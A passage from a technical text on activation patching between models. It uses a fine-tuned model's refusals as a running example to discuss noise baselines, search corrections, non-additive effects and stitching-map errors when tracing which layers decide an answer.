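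The experimenter should record the answer as well as the margin. In the row for layer 3, the margin is slightly towards "Sure", but the hybrid's answer is a question about which kind of padlock it is. In the row for layer 2, the margin is so close to zero that a small disturbance could determine the first word. The first word can also be misleading, since a reply that begins "Sure, but I can't help with that" is a refusal. The experimenter therefore has to read some complete replies, generated by repeating the patch at each new token.

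The experimenter next narrows the patch after layer 4 to particular positions. Suppose fine-tuned states at the positions after the request give a margin of +1.5, while those at the request give −2.7. Then the later positions carry the refusal by this depth. As the previous section showed, a change in how lower layers encode the request could still have caused the refusal, so the experimenter should repeat the position patches in those layers.

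None of these patches shows what in the request triggers the refusal. Finding that out requires testing edited requests, such as one that describes the same problem without the word "padlock".

### Requests that switch in only one direction

Now suppose that the fine-tuned model also refuses to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Patching its state into the base model does not cause a refusal until the patch after layer 6, where success is automatic. Patching the base model's state into the fine-tuned model prevents the refusal at layer 2 and every later layer.

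This refusal needs changes in both the lower and the upper layers. Five fine-tuned layers under the base model's last layer do not produce it, and neither do four fine-tuned layers on top of two base layers. Comparing the two directions gives four patterns:

| | Base state stops the refusal from an early layer | Base state stops it only from a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned state causes a refusal from an early layer** | the lower layers decide | fine-tuned lower or upper layers are enough |
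| **Fine-tuned state causes a refusal only from a late layer** | both lower and upper layers must be fine-tuned | the upper layers decide |

Patching only from the fine-tuned model into the base model would not distinguish the two patterns in the bottom row. Averaging over inputs also obscures them. If the lower layers determine the answer in half the disagreements and the upper layers determine it in the other half, a patch in the middle of the network switches 50% of the answers. Counting the inputs that follow each pattern would reveal the two groups.

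### Inputs near the decision boundary

Some answers switch under almost any disturbance because the model barely preferred them. Shewale and colleagues treat compression as random noise added to the margin $m$ between two answers. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 31% for a margin of half a standard deviation and 2% for a margin of two. In all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, at least 89% of flips had margins below two standard deviations.

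Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice answers. When they compressed a 70-billion-parameter model, 13.2% of its wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of its right ones. Before compression, the model's chosen answer led the next option by an average of 0.43 in probability when it was wrong, compared with 0.76 when it was right. Disagreement sets probably contain many inputs with small leads, because a small difference between two models is enough to make their answers differ on those inputs.

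To estimate how often disturbance alone changes the answer, an experimenter can patch inputs on which both models agree, chosen so that the recipient's margins match those in the disagreement set. If 20% of these answers change, a 25% switch rate on the disagreements is weak evidence of transfer. But this baseline may be too low, because the donor's state on these inputs favours the answer the recipient already gives.

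Patches unrelated to the donor's decision provide a stricter control. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied how language models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In its main example, patching in the state from a prompt with a number on the other side of the threshold changed nearly every answer. States from unrelated prompts changed about 4% of answers, and random vectors of matched length changed about 2%. An answer counted as changed only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that merely ruin the output.

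The formula is too rough to replace such controls. It predicted too many flips for every reward model but too few for one language model used as a judge, where it predicted 23.6% and 37.6% occurred.

Some disagreements are too small to trace. Laubrock's scores for the same unpatched model differed by up to 0.10 nats per item between two types of GPU. In work described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland report only the flips beyond those caused by software engine changes, restarts and batching.

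Retraining provides another baseline. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) shows, on eight datasets, that one additional training run is a better predictor of which answers will change on retraining than a single model's uncertainty. The engineer could repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed. If the new model explains how to open the padlock, the original refusal may be due more to chance in that training run than to the training data.

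### Searching many layers and positions

A sweep over 32 layers, 10 groups of positions and both directions makes 640 patches per input. If each has a 1% chance of switching the answer by accident, about six will do so.

Dalton shows how a promising result from such a search can disappear. The search patched in states from a matched problem to try to make a model continue an addition as though a digit had been carried. It tested 93 settings, combining 31 layers with three lengths of text, on 16 problems. On 64 new problems, the chosen setting moved the margin slightly in the wrong direction, by −0.006 and −0.016 nats in the two checkpoints, and never produced the predicted answer.

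The remedy is to choose the layer and positions using some disagreements and test them on others. For a single request, paraphrases can supply both sets if the two models disagree about them too. The engineer might choose layer 4 using ten versions of the padlock request and test it on ten more.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing an explanation with those the same method produces for randomised models. The approach adapts easily to a sweep. Let $T$ be the largest effect anywhere in the real sweep, and $T_b$ the largest effect in a complete sweep with the $b$-th of $B$ random donors. Then

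$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B}.$$

If none of 99 random donors produces an effect as large as the real donor's, $p$ is 0.01. Using the largest effect from each sweep corrects for the number of layers and positions searched.

### Effects that do not add up

Narrowing a patch is complicated because each layer or position does not contribute a fixed share of the effect. *In-Context Fixation* reports that patching single layers of a small language model recovered 47.8%, 42.4% and 25.9% of the effect. These figures already total 116%, so they cannot be separate shares of it. By contrast, when Zhang and Nanda patched adjacent layers together, the peak effects were 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

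Patching more components can also recover less of the difference. In one model, Thavarasa and Sukumar recovered only 9% of it by patching every attention head in the late layers, but 58% by patching ten of those heads. The other heads presumably counteracted the ten.

Token positions can behave in the same way. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* examines 36 cases in which trained vectors placed before a logic problem changed a model's answer. Restoring the original states at every prompt token at a late layer removed 80% of the change in the margin. Restoring only the answer token removed 5%, and restoring only the tokens of the logic problem removed none of it. An experimenter who discarded every group of tokens with a small individual effect might have concluded that the answer could not be restored.

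A safer method starts with a patch that switches the answer and removes one group of positions or components at a time, restoring any group whose removal undoes the switch. The order of removal can affect the result, so several orders are worth trying. The smallest set found that still switches the answer is sufficient in the recipient. Patching the same set from the recipient into the donor tests whether it is also necessary in the donor.

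### Unusual inputs and learned maps

Independently trained models need a stitching map, and disagreements may be exactly the inputs on which the map is least reliable. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, developed a score for how similarly two networks represent a single input. The score compares the rows for input $i$ in the two similarity tables that CKA uses, here called $K(Y)$ and $K(Z)$:

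$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i = \cos\big(K(Y)_i,\, K(Z)_i\big).$$

They compared image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. CKA exceeds 0.9 for such pairs, but on average about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks' predictions differed most on the images with low scores.

Other studies support this link between representations and answers. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) rotated the representations of many models into a shared space and found that images had more similar representations across models when more models gave them the same label. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours different models have in common. A small network could predict this overlap from one model's representation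 alone, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77.

These studies did not transplant anything, so they do not show that the unusual representations cause the different answers. Their scores could help an experimenter choose which disagreements to trace. The scores also suggest that a learned map could have a low average error but large errors on unusual images. For example, a map with a relative error of 2% on 9,290 ordinary images and 50% on 710 unusual ones has an average error of only about 5%. A third answer on one of the unusual images might then come from the map instead of the donor.

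The experimenter can set aside unusual inputs on which both models agree and check that the stitched model still gives the shared answer. If it often fails on these inputs, a failure on a disagreement is uninformative. Direct matching on the disagreements would not solve this problem, since it favours the recipient's answers.

To check whether the conversion causes the switch in answer, the experimenter can repeat the test on the disputed input with a different donor: a second copy of the recipient, trained from a different seed, that gives the same answer as the recipient on that input. The experimenter fits a map from this copy to the recipient in the same way as for the original donor. If the stitched model still changes the answer, the switch seen with the original donor may be an artefact of the conversion.
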